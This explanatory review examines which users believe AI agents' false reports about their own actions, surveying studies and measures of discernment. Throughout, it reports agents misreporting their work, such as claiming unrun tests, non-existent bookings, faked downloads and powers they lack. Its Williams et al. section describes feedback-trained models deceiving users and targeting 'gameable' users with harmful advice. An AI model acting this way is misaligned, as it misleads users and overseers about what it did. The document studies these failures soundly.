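# Which users are most likely to believe an AI's false claims about its own actions

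## What a false self-report is and how belief in one is measured

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks on a computer, such as editing files, running commands, searching the web and sending messages. When it stops, it normally writes the user a message about what it did, called the work report. The software that runs the agent also logs the commands and their results in an execution record. When the report contradicts the record, the user has to decide whether to believe the report, often without seeing the record, and some users may be easier to mislead than others. No known study compares how readily different groups of users believe such reports. The evidence comes from studies of related questions, so it matters what each study counted as belief.

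In one logged programming session, a developer had an agent working on a pull request, a set of proposed changes that waits for a project's maintainers to accept it. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests and upload were real, but "Done" was false because the agent had sent its work to the project's main copy instead of the contributor's own copy, which the pull request drew on. The developer noticed because the pull request's page still showed conflicts. When the developer objected, the agent tried a second upload that changed nothing, then found the mistake and delivered the work.

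A false self-report is a statement by an AI about its own actions, checks, progress or powers that its records or abilities contradict. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, use the wider term "unfaithful reporting", which covers both false and unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results. They found at least one such claim in 37.24% of the reports they sampled, but they warn that a gap in the support for a claim does not prove it false. Wrong predictions are not false self-reports. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, since "this should work now" may turn out wrong without being a false self-report. By contrast, an agent in one of their sessions made a false claim about the present state of its work when it said that all ten parts of a task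 were in place and the feature worked from end to end. The user's next message was an error about a missing database column.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) define upward deception formally in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*. Let Φ be a function that gives 1 if a task succeeded and 0 if it failed, g the user's goal, R the final report and τ the full trajectory of what the agent did. Upward deception occurs when Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), meaning that a reader would conclude from the report that the task succeeded but from the trajectory that it failed. This definition misses false claims that don't affect whether the task appears to have succeeded. For example, an agent in Yang and colleagues' collection correctly created four to-do files but reported that the number pending had gone from 6 to 14, when it had gone from 6 to 10. The task succeeded according to both the report and the trajectory,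 so the inequality does not hold, even though the report gave the user a false number.

None of these definitions requires an intention to deceive. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents with their own computers and a shared group chat pursue open-ended goals. She avoids the word "lies" because none of the project's 16 models had been caught writing down an intention to lie and then lying. Intent makes little difference to the user, who will wait just as long for a reply to an email the agent never sent whether or not the agent meant to deceive them.

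### Five kinds of false self-report

The simplest kind of false self-report claims an action the AI never took. In the AI Village, the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported that it had sent outreach emails and had landing pages up for its online shop, and a fan wrote in to point out that none of this had happened. Guo and colleagues produced a harder-to-detect variant by asking agents to download a document without giving them a download tool. Some agents wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and reported a successful download. A user who opens the folder to check will find a file there, so the easiest check seems to confirm the false report.

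An agent may also report the result of a check it never ran. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of how well coding agents build other agents, the OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its finished program produced the required output on both practice cases, but the finished file differed from every version the model had run. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) looks for cruder cases by comparing an agent's final message with its command log, and counts the runs in which the agent claims passing tests but ran none. In a related kind of false report, the agent runs the check but misstates the result, so asking whether it ran the check would not expose the error. One of Yang and colleagues' agents ran a code checker, kept only the line of output showing that the checker had gone through 236 files and applied no fixes, and announced "All clean." That line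 can appear alongside errors, and a later check found one.

An AI may also falsely claim to be working on a task in the background. TechRadar's *I can’t actually keep working on a long, manual task like this* describes how the site's senior editor for AI gave ChatGPT nine photographs of printed tables to turn into a spreadsheet. After an hour he asked how much longer it would take, and ChatGPT replied that it needed two to three hours. The next day it had produced nothing, and it then stated that it could not work on such a task between messages.

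Sometimes the agent claims an ability it lacks. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, describes how ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner, over some 300 hours that he had discovered world-changing mathematics. When Brooks realised what had happened, ChatGPT told him that it was escalating the conversation to OpenAI, and later that it had marked the exchange for human review. It could do neither. In Tom’s Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, a writer asks ChatGPT's voice mode for a ten-minute timer and is told that it is running, but the alarm never sounds. The timer could also count as an action never taken, but the separate category is useful because a user who knows what the system can do needs no record to reject the claim.

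Finally, an agent may invent an account of how it reached an answer. Some of Guo and colleagues' agents could not open the file the user had named, so they took figures from a similarly named file in the same folder and presented them as coming from the right one. Another agent searched for the dose of a drug, logged that it had found none, and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Even if such an answer happened to be correct, the account of its origin would still be false. The TechRadar episode appears to include another example. ChatGPT first explained the missing spreadsheet by saying that the editor's question about timing had "paused the build", but it later admitted that it could not have been building anything in the meantime.

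### Why these claims are hard to check

If a chatbot gets the usual dose of a drug wrong, the user can check it in a reference book or ask a pharmacist. A claim that an agent read the patient's file before answering is harder to check, because it concerns one event on one machine and often the only good evidence is the execution record. Guo and colleagues treat that record as a black box to the user, who can judge the work only by the final report. Yang and colleagues note that even among professional developers, the report is often the only account of the work anyone reads before accepting the result. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list "limited visibility" among the failures in delegated work and add that background execution gives users fewer chances to see what is going on.

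Researchers also have trouble telling from a chat log whether an agent acted. Tang and colleagues had a language model search chat logs for episodes in which an agent had let its user down, then used a second pass to remove poorly supported ones. The most common reason for rejection was that the agent might have taken the supposedly missing action without the chat log showing it. If a transcript leaves trained analysts unsure whether an agent did something, a casual user will not be able to tell from it either.

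Checking whether a self-report is false takes time, access and skill, in proportions that vary by case. Checking the timer takes ten minutes. Checking the pull request took a glance at a web page, for someone who knew which page to open and what "conflicts" meant. Another agent in Yang and colleagues' cases reported a website "deployed and healthy" when the healthy version was the old one, which a user could find out only by comparing version identifiers. For Brooks, the obstacle was access. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later studied the conversation, asked the company whether ChatGPT could report conversations and learned that it could not. Brooks had repeatedly written to OpenAI's support staff about his situation and received mostly generic replies.

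### Belief, trust and overreliance

Users believe a self-report when they take it as true, which shows in what they say or in whether they act on the report without checking it. Most of the available research instead measures how much people say they trust a system, or how often they over-rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines overreliance as accepting incorrect AI advice. The opposite error, under-reliance, is rejecting correct advice.

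A person's stated trust in an AI doesn't always match their belief in a particular claim it makes. Adler had left OpenAI with a public warning that AI companies were racing ahead without adequate safety work, and he knew how its systems operated. He would presumably not have scored high on a trust questionnaire. Yet ChatGPT claimed so insistently to have reported itself that he wondered whether it had gained the ability since he left. Conversely, a developer who thinks highly of an agent in general can look at a page full of conflicts and disbelieve the agent's "Done."

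Accepting an agent's work is also an unreliable sign of believing its report. A developer may merge the work while doubting the report, because a colleague will review it anyway or because an error would do little harm. Yang and colleagues cite a review by Baltes and colleagues that cautions against inferring trust from acceptance for a similar reason, since people may be relying on the institution's procedures rather than on the assistant. Checking a report does not necessarily show doubt either, because a careful person may verify reports that she fully believes.

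Laboratory results on overreliance are also hard to apply to self-reports. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a design in which participants answer a question alone, see the AI's advice, and then give a final answer. Participants overrely if their first answer was right and they switch after seeing wrong advice. If the first answer and the advice already agree, the experimenter can infer nothing about reliance. But a user who has handed over a task usually has no first answer to the question "did the agent run the tests?", so she has nothing to switch from. Overreliance on wrong answers is therefore at best indirect evidence of belief in false self-reports, even when the experiment is a good one.

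### Discernment and response bias

A more suitable experiment would show people a mixture of true and false reports and record which ones they accept. Two quantities come out of it. Discernment is how well a person tells true reports from false ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject reports whatever their truth. The tools come from signal detection theory, which *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies to people deciding whether to take an AI's advice. The usual measure of discernment is d' (d-prime):

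d' = z(share of true reports accepted) − z(share of false reports accepted)

Here z converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is about 1.28 and z(30%) is about −0.52. Someone who accepts true and false reports equally often has a d' of zero, however trusting or suspicious she is. The measure of response bias, c, is the average of the same two z values with the sign reversed. It is negative for someone who leans towards accepting reports and positive for someone who leans towards rejecting them.

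The following three groups are invented for illustration.

| Invented group | True reports accepted | False reports accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 1.81 | −0.38 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 0.76 | −0.90 |
| C | 60% | 30% | 0.78 | 0.14 |

Groups A and C believe equally few false reports, but C is no better than B at telling true reports from false ones. Its members are just more suspicious, so they also reject more true reports. Suppose each group reads 100 reports, of which 80 are true. A and C each accept 6 false reports, but A rejects 8 true ones and C rejects 32, and each true report rejected leads to a needless check or repeated work. An experiment that used only false reports would rate A and C the same and B much worse. If the experimenter counted only the false reports that people believed, a training course that made B respond like C would look like a success.

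More suspicion does not always help. In the model in *Beyond AI advice*, a tendency to accept AI output raises accuracy when the AI is right more often than the person, and can lower it when the person is the better judge. For self-reports, the best level of suspicion would depend on how often the reports are false, how much harm a missed falsehood does and how much effort a check takes.

z is infinite at 0% and 100%, which is a problem because a participant who sees ten true reports may well accept all ten. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people tell AI teammates from human ones, solves this by adding half a response to the count and one to the total, so that ten out of ten becomes 10.5 out of 11, or about 95%. The same correction would work for self-reports, though the study's findings about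 people may not apply to them.

### AI literacy and technical skill

"Less technical users" can mean users with little AI literacy or users with little technical skill. AI literacy is knowledge of what AI systems can and cannot do and how they fail. Researchers measure it with a test or by asking people to rate themselves. Technical skill is ability in the field of the task, such as programming. A good programmer can see from a log that no test ran, but may still believe that a chatbot can alert its maker. Someone who has never written code, but knows that an ordinary chatbot stops working when its message ends, will not leave it overnight to finish a spreadsheet.

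Technical skill, then, probably helps most with claims about actions and checks, where it makes checking easier, and AI literacy with claims about background work and missing powers, where no record is needed. This is a guess based on the nature of the claims. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) gives one reason not to expect too much from skill. It compared ways of presenting AI help and found that designs that lead with a recommendation got people to settle for less evidence, even if they were experts in the subject, though overall accuracy stayed similar.

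AI literacy goes out of date. Adler's doubt was reasonable, since companies add abilities without every former employee hearing about them. TechRadar's editor wrote that ChatGPT cannot work in the background, but the product's separate agent mode could already do so at the time.

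## Theory and simulation: why some users would be easier to mislead

Whether AI literacy or technical skill protects people from an AI's false reports about its own actions depends on why people believe those reports. They may believe whatever they read until something makes them suspicious, they may compare each claim with their idea of what the system can do, or they may find checking too much trouble. Each explanation implies that different users are the easiest to mislead. None of them explains why an agent would make false reports, but simulations from 2024 showed that training an agent on users' approval can lead it to do so.

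### Belief by default

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, argues in his truth-default theory that people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion. Until then, it does not occur to them that a statement might be false. In *When to believe lies*, a short essay for IAI, he argues that assessing every statement would be too much work for anyone. Belief is also usually correct, since most people are honest most of the time.

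Suspicious people still tend to believe what they are told. In an experiment that Levine and Steve McCornack published in 1990, even participants in the high-suspicion group leaned towards belief, and Levine has never seen a leaning towards disbelief in his own data. Such people have left the default, because they are asking whether a statement is true, but their response bias still favours accepting it. Their discernment is also poor, since people in most experiments tell truths from lies only slightly better than chance. Levine attributes this to their reliance on how the speaker comes across. His article *Truth-Default Theory (TDT)* emphasises the content and context of a message instead. A user applying this to a work report would ignore the confident wording and ask whether the claims fit what else they know about the task.

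Levine developed the theory to explain how people deceive each other. In *Automated Trust* (2026), he applies it to AI, starting with students who used references an AI had made up. Users may have even less reason to suspect an agent than a person, since an agent has no obvious motive to lie about a test. But the argument that belief is usually correct is weaker for agents, because more than a third of the work reports in Yang and colleagues' sample contained a false or unsupported claim. Most statements in those reports may still have been true, in which case a user who believed every statement would usually be right about any one of them but often wrong about some part of the job.

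Truth-default theory suggests that less technical users will notice fewer triggers, though it gives no reason to think that they start out more trusting than anyone else. For example, the conflicts on the pull request's page would not have made someone suspicious if they did not know the term.

### The user's picture of the system

A user may also test a claim against what she believes the system can do. If she thinks a chatbot can email its maker, she has no reason to doubt a claim that it did. This would explain why Allan Brooks could believe ChatGPT had reported their conversation to OpenAI, and why Steven Adler, whose knowledge of the system might have been out of date, hesitated.

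A mistaken understanding of what AI can do can lead users to reject true claims as well as believe false ones. Someone convinced that no AI can work in the background will reject a true report from an agent that does. In signal detection terms, an accurate understanding improves discernment, while a low opinion of AI in general only shifts response bias.

A user's picture of what an AI system can do helps her rule out only impossible claims. Coding agents can run tests, so knowing their abilities gives an expert no more reason than a beginner to reject the statement "I ran the tests". To doubt it, she would also have to know how agents fail, and specifically that they sometimes report tests they did not run. This is an argument, not an established theory. Surveys can measure how common mistaken pictures are, but not whether they cause people to believe particular reports.

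### The cost of checking

People may also leave a report unchecked because checking isn't worth it. Suppose that p is the user's estimate of the chance that the report is false, L is the loss that she would avoid by finding out in time, and k is the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. She gains on average by checking when

p × L > k

If a user thinks there is a 5% chance that a report is false, and believing a false report would lose her two hours, a check is worth up to six minutes of her time. Checking is worthwhile for a programmer who can read the log in two minutes, but not for an equally suspicious beginner who would need an hour to find and understand it. Skipping the check therefore doesn't show that a user believes the report. A check is worth less if it can itself mislead, such as looking in a folder for a download that the agent faked.

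### Where the predictions differ

All three explanations predict that less technical users will accept more false reports, because these users notice fewer triggers for suspicion, understand the system less accurately and need more effort for each check. So finding this difference in an experiment would not show which explanation is right.

A skilled user who could check but doesn't is more informative. Suppose a programmer can open the execution record with one click and has a lot to lose, but accepts the report anyway. If users skipped checking only because of the time and effort it takes, she would have looked, unless she thought a false report extremely unlikely. Truth-default theory can explain her behavior, because on that theory she never considered whether the report was true. The argument from pictures can also explain it, if her picture doesn't include agents that invent test results.

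The explanations also differ on what would change her behaviour. If the effort of checking is the obstacle, making the record even quicker to reach should help, but not if she never thinks of looking. If she believes claims by default, a visible contradiction should help, such as a test count that doesn't match the project. If she has the wrong idea of how agents behave, she needs an explanation of how they misreport their work. Raising the stakes should lead to more checking if effort is the obstacle, but on truth-default theory it would do so only if the stakes made her suspicious.

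The explanations also differ in what they predict when an AI claims powers it lacks. Brooks had almost no way to check whether ChatGPT had alerted OpenAI, and most experts wouldn't either. The explanation based on the difficulty of checking therefore predicts that hardly anyone will check such a claim, but not who will believe it. The explanation based on users' mental pictures of the AI predicts a large gap in belief between people who know the product and people who don't.

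### Training on approval: the booking task

Users' approval can also shape what a model reports. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost AI companies nothing to collect and are a tempting source of training data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what might happen if a company trained directly on these ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training.

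In each round the model held many conversations with simulated users. A second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. A reply's score was the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the second model gave each one. The researchers labelled the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-down, then trained the model to make replies like those in the thumbs-up group more likely and replies like those in the thumbs-down group less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising.

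One of their four tasks was to book flights, hotels, restaurants or events. The booking tool always returned an error, which the user could not see. Users tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned not to mention it. In one conversation, a user wanted a rooftop table for an anniversary. The reservation system was down, and the error message included an instruction not to provide false information. The trained model replied that it had booked the table. In other conversations, it tried to talk the user out of the booking or kept asking for details as if the tool had never failed.

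The mean rating in this task rose from 2.91 to 8.28 out of 10, according to the version that Williams and colleagues published in 2025. The rating measures the simulated users' satisfaction, not how often the model lied. A model trained only on giving advice about risky actions, such as gambling or skipping medication, also scored 7.68 in the booking task and consistently lied about bookings. A company's model could therefore make false claims about its own actions even if the company never rewarded such claims.

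Filtering the training data mostly changed the model's behaviour rather than fixing it. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, reject harmful conversations before training. GPT-4o-mini had access to the failed tool calls, and its instructions defined hiding errors from the user as deception. The trained model stopped announcing bookings that did not exist, but it learned to steer users away from booking at all. When one user wondered whether subtitles would be tiring, it suggested trying a shorter film before buying a festival pass, which left the user with no false claim to check.

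### Targeting: the therapy task

The paper's best-known result comes from the therapy task. Simulated users described problems such as drinking, gambling or violent anger to a chatbot that had notes on their history and character. Some users, whom the researchers called "gameable", gave high ratings when the chatbot endorsed the harmful behaviour, while the rest preferred responsible advice. The notes described the gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

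Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to single them out. The researchers illustrated this with a restaurant owner who shouted at his staff and his wife, presented in two versions that differed only in the character traits in the notes. The model encouraged the independent version to explore the causes of his anger but told the gameable version to yell more often.

The ratings show why treating gameable users differently benefited the model. A model trained only with gameable users got an average rating of 8.61 from them but 1.42 from the others, while the original model got 4.3 and 6.79. These figures imply that a model that had to treat everyone alike would raise its average rating by switching to the harmful style only if more than about 55% of users were gameable. A model that can tell users apart can raise its average by using that style only with gameable users,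 however few they are. After training with 2% gameable users, the model got 6.5 from gameable users and 7.14 from the others, so both groups were more satisfied than they had been with the original model. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, the team's summary, suggests that the number of gameable examples may matter more than their share. Even a small share of a very large user base would supply many examples.

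The model could also learn to identify gameable users by a trait other than gullibility. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, Williams and colleagues made favourite colour the only difference in the notes. The model learned that users who liked red were gameable, and it learned this faster than it had learned to use gullibility. When users' opening messages were identical, the model could tell the two groups apart only by their later replies. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

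The experiment did not test whether models learn to lie about their actions to gullible people. The researchers point out that their "gullible" users were not gullible in how they gave ratings, since they reliably rewarded approval of what they already wanted to do. These users also weren't mistaken about anything the chatbot had done. The targeting did not carry over to bookings either, as the model from the 2% experiment scored 2.89 in the booking task, almost the same as the original model.

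In the booking task, the researchers treated every user as easy to deceive. They wrote that the inability to see everything the model does "affects all users equally", and Carroll said in a talk that users can't really verify a booking, "at least in the moment". This is true of the simulation, where no user could open the booking record, but real users differ. One might ask for a confirmation number or call the restaurant, while another might learn only on arrival that the booking was never made. If the first gave a thumbs-down and the second had already given a thumbs-up, a model might learn from cues in the conversation to be honest with users like the first and lie to users like the second. The therapy result makes this plausible, but no known study has demonstrated it for false self-reports.

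### What the standard tests missed

Williams and colleagues also tested the trained models for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and for toxic language. One sycophancy test measured whether a model changed its quiz answers to match the user's suggestion, and the other measured whether it judged a piece of writing more favorably if the user liked it. The toxicity test had the model complete unfinished sentences.

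| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Booking task | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy task, all users gameable | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy task, 2% gameable | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy task, all gameable, with added safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

The scores of the model that lied about bookings did not change. This is not very surprising, because none of the tests gave it a tool that could fail. The model that targeted 2% of users looked slightly better than the original, presumably because the test questions did not contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data improved the scores further but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy task.

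### Limits and later work

No real person took part in these simulations. In the booking and therapy tasks, the simulated user was the same small model the researchers were training. The simulated booking tool also failed every time, which a real one wouldn't. The researchers saw similar harmful behaviour emerge in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They expected stronger training methods to make the manipulation more effective, but did not test this. The simulations show that a reward for satisfying users can produce false self-reports, but not how often this happens in commercial products or which people would believe the reports.

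No known study has repeated the booking task with real users, but later work is relevant to parts of it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a chatbot with real users, found that predictions of users' thumbs-up were unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question but reacted to a final, concrete answer, so the predictions favoured long replies over questions. Users would presumably also favour "your table is booked" over "the booking failed, shall I try another date?", although the report did not examine false claims about actions.

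There is also some evidence that real people give good ratings to an AI that is working against them. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which AI advisers had a hidden objective. Participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful.

Jiang and colleagues themselves tested whether models exploit vulnerable customers when a business gives them a hidden sales goal. They did not train the models on users' feedback. Each customer message came in two versions, one that disclosed a vulnerability and a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". The researchers counted how often a reply used the disclosed situation as a reason or as pressure, and calculated

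targeting = (rate with goal − rate without goal) for vulnerable customers − (rate with goal − rate without goal) for controls

Across nine open models with an openly stated goal, targeting was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money, 6.7 points for anxious ones, and −3.4 points for those who wrote that they didn't really understand how such things worked. The negative figure means the models exploited a lack of knowledge less than its opposite. Models also differed widely in how often they pursued the goal. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pursued it in at most 2.1% of replies, while Google's Gemini models pursued it in more than 86% when it was openly stated.

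The negative figure counts against the idea that models automatically single out people who admit to knowing little. But it covers only replies that used the customer's lack of knowledge as an argument. A model could push such a customer just as hard without mentioning that lack of knowledge, and the customer might be less able to spot what was wrong with the advice.

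## Experiments on AI literacy and technical skill

If the theories are right, people who know little about AI, or about the field an agent works in, should accept more of its false reports than experts do. No known experiment has tested this by showing both groups true and false work reports. Research on agents' reports has mostly measured how often they are wrong, and experts or other AI models have done nearly all the checking, as *Beyond fabrication* (2026) notes in its review of work on AI research agents.

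*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that ordinary users have described online. In 10.3% of these accounts, an agent had misstated its own actions. But users can report only the false claims they recognized as false, so this figure doesn't measure how many others they believed.

In the most closely related experiments, researchers either ask people to find faults in an AI's analysis, code or advice, or compare what people know about AI with how they use it.

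### Finding faults with and without technical skill

Business users often miss mistakes in an AI's data analysis even when they are looking for them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each assessed eight analyses of a television company's sales data. They saw a plain-English account of the AI's method and results, but not the code. Every task carried a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, and the three best performers would earn $6 on top of the basic $8. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before criticising it.

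Even so, they caught no flaw consistently, and all ten missed some flaws that could have led to a bad business decision. Lack of technical knowledge explains only part of this. In one task, the AI had to estimate how much the best price between $800 and $1,200 would raise sales, but it tried only $1,000. Noticing this requires no knowledge of statistics, but only five of the ten did. When Virk and Liu gave new participants a version that set out the AI's steps under separate headings, eight of nine noticed. When the researchers also listed two alternative methods beside each step, only four of nine did, perhaps because the extra technical detail was distracting.

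Participants were better at spotting errors in the text than omissions from it. For example, although they worked in marketing or sales, most did not notice that the AI had ignored holidays when it explained sudden peaks in sales. A false claim to have run a test poses a similar problem, because the evidence against it is a command missing from the log.

Virk and Liu edited the accounts to match the code, so participants never read a false description of what the AI had done. The study found that non-technical people miss a lot even after a warning, but it had no comparison group of programmers, so it does not show whether technical people would miss less.

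Programmers also have trouble judging AI-written assertions, which are lines of code that state what should be true of a program's result and raise an error if it isn't. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested 86 Python programmers in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. Each programmer saw ten short functions, each with a description of what it should do and an AI-written assertion to check it. In one example, the function had to list the numbers that two lists have in common, without repeats. The faulty assertion looked reasonable, but it required 1 to appear twice in the answer if it appeared twice in the first list, so it would have raised an error when the function was working properly.

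The programmers accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 in both cases, so it did not indicate when they were wrong. These rates give a discernment (d') of about 0.62 and a response bias (c) of about −0.33, so the programmers could only weakly tell correct assertions from incorrect ones and leaned towards accepting them.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the case of an agent falsely reporting a check, since a coding agent's "all tests pass" means little if the tests are faulty. But the statements were about how code behaves rather than what an agent did, and the programmers had everything they needed to judge them, which a user reading a work report often does not. The experiment also included no non-programmers, who could hardly have attempted the task, so it cannot show how much programming skill helps. It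 shows that skilled people can accept about half of the bad checks even with the evidence on screen.

### Tutors and online participants

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared people with and without professional tutoring experience. In the experiment, 47 trained tutors and 48 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Everyone first took a short lesson on effective praise, then judged five sets of 20 responses, one without help and four with advice from the AI model GPT-4. The researchers chose the responses so that this advice was wrong on 4 of every 20.

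Chen and colleagues report that when the AI was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66.0% of the time and the online participants 74.4%. These averages include the set without AI advice. In the four sets with advice, the error rates come to about 70% and 80%. Without advice, the two groups got 52% and 54% of items of the same kind wrong, so bad advice added about 18 percentage points to the tutors' error rate and 26 to the online participants'.

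The tutors also rejected more of the good advice, so this result may not show that skill protects people. They judged 71.2% of the responses correctly, compared with 74.7% for the online participants. The AI was right on 16 of the 20 items, so each group's accuracy and error rate together show how often that group accepted correct advice.

| Group | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d' | c |
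|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 82% | 70% | 0.40 | −0.71 |
| Online participants | 89% | 80% | 0.41 | −1.03 |

On these figures, the two groups were equally poor at telling good advice from bad. The tutors accepted less wrong advice only because they accepted less advice overall.

The calculation is rough because it uses group averages. The groups also differed in age as well as training, with the tutors averaging 22 and the online participants 39. And the tutors were not measurably better at this particular task. Without AI advice, they judged 69.6% of the responses correctly, compared with 71.4% for the online participants, perhaps because the lesson had given everyone the same rules. The experiment may therefore be better evidence of how professionals treat advice in their own field than of how skill affects discernment.

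### Explanations can make errors more convincing

In several of these studies, adding an explanation made people more likely to accept a mistake. When GPT-4 gave written reasons with its verdict, tutors accepted 75% of its wrong verdicts, up from 66%, and online participants accepted 80%, up from about 76%. Highlighting the relevant words in the response had no clear effect.

In Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, most of the assertions came with a comment describing them in ordinary English, and the rest had none. Comments did not improve accuracy overall. Programmers were less accurate with poor comments, which left out a condition or added one, than with good ones. Poor comments also raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, from 3.99 with no comment. An explanation's length alone may raise confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on confidence and AI,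 describes an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

An agent's work report is an explanation of what it did, so a detailed false report, with file names and a count of passing tests, may convince more people than a bare "Done". Programming skill may not protect them, though no one has tested any of this directly.

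### AI literacy and willingness to use AI

People who know less about AI tend to be more eager to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this pattern in a comparison of 27 countries and in six further studies. In the six studies, they tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice quizzes of 17 or 25 questions instead of asking them how much they knew.

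In one of these studies, 234 undergraduates took the longer quiz and then rated how much they would rely on a chatbot to write four assignments for them, from 1 (not using it) to 5 (handing in its work unchanged). Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would be about half a point less willing. The difference is modest, but similar results appeared in samples of around 1,000 people.

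In one of the larger samples, people with low scores thought AI less capable than high scorers did and feared its effects on humanity more, so their keenness to use it did not come from a high opinion of its abilities. Tully and colleagues argue that AI seems magical to people who don't understand how it works, and that their awe makes them want to use it. They suggest that companies might aim more of their marketing at such people. A teaching summary, the American Marketing Association's *Those who know less about AI are more likely to adopt it* (2025), adds that selling AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate what it can do, which would make them more likely to believe claims that it has powers it lacks.

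The pattern depends on the task. In the last study, 1,006 people said whether they would prefer an AI or a human to do various jobs. People with low AI literacy were more inclined than those with high literacy to choose the AI for jobs that seemed to need human qualities, such as humour or emotion. The reverse was true for jobs that seemed to need only abilities that machines share, such as logic or calculation. The tasks people most often give to agents, such as running tests, sorting files and filling in spreadsheets, are closer to logic and calculation, so users with high AI literacy may be more inclined to choose an AI for them.

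### AI literacy and overconfidence

A second well-known result, from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), seems to point the other way. In the paper's first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the admission test for American law schools and had to consult ChatGPT at least once on each. They averaged 12.98 correct answers, about three more than people without AI in an earlier study, but thought they had got 16.50 right. In a second study, participants who used ChatGPT still overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, despite being offered a bonus for accurate estimates.

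After the first study's test, participants rated their own AI literacy in a questionnaire. Those who claimed more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their test scores by more. The correlation was 0.21, so claimed understanding accounts for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. The other two parts of the questionnaire, on judging AI critically and on using it in practice, had no clear relation to overestimation. But people who rated themselves highly on any of the three parts were more confident in their answers on average.

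Fernandes and colleagues also measured something close to discernment, using the confidence ratings that participants gave after each question. The probability that a participant was more confident about a randomly chosen question she got right than about one she got wrong averaged 0.62, where 0.5 is chance. None of the three literacy scores was clearly related to this figure, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.05. A study of this size would probably have detected a correlation of 0.2, so any benefit from literacy was probably small.

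People who thought they understood AI were more confident in their AI-assisted answers, but no better at knowing which of those answers were wrong. For false self-reports, this matters more than the study's headline finding about overconfidence. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests a reason in Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*: AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with AI systems.

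### AI literacy and reliance

Knowing AI's weaknesses may help users more than general knowledge of AI. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026), 149 people in India and the United States wrote short pieces, such as a description of a favourite food, while an AI suggested how to continue each sentence. The researchers measured reliance as the share of the final text that came from the AI. In a four-question survey, participants rated their ability to recognise AI, how often they used it, and their awareness of its limits and shortcomings.

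Only awareness of AI's limits predicted lower reliance. The share of text written by the AI was about 5 percentage points lower for each extra point on the seven-point awareness scale. This exploratory analysis covered only the 109 participants who had seen information about the AI's supposed values. The AI's suggestions, such as an ending for a sentence about cornbread, also couldn't usefully be judged true or false. Accepting one didn't mean a participant had been deceived, so a lower share of AI text doesn't show better judgement.

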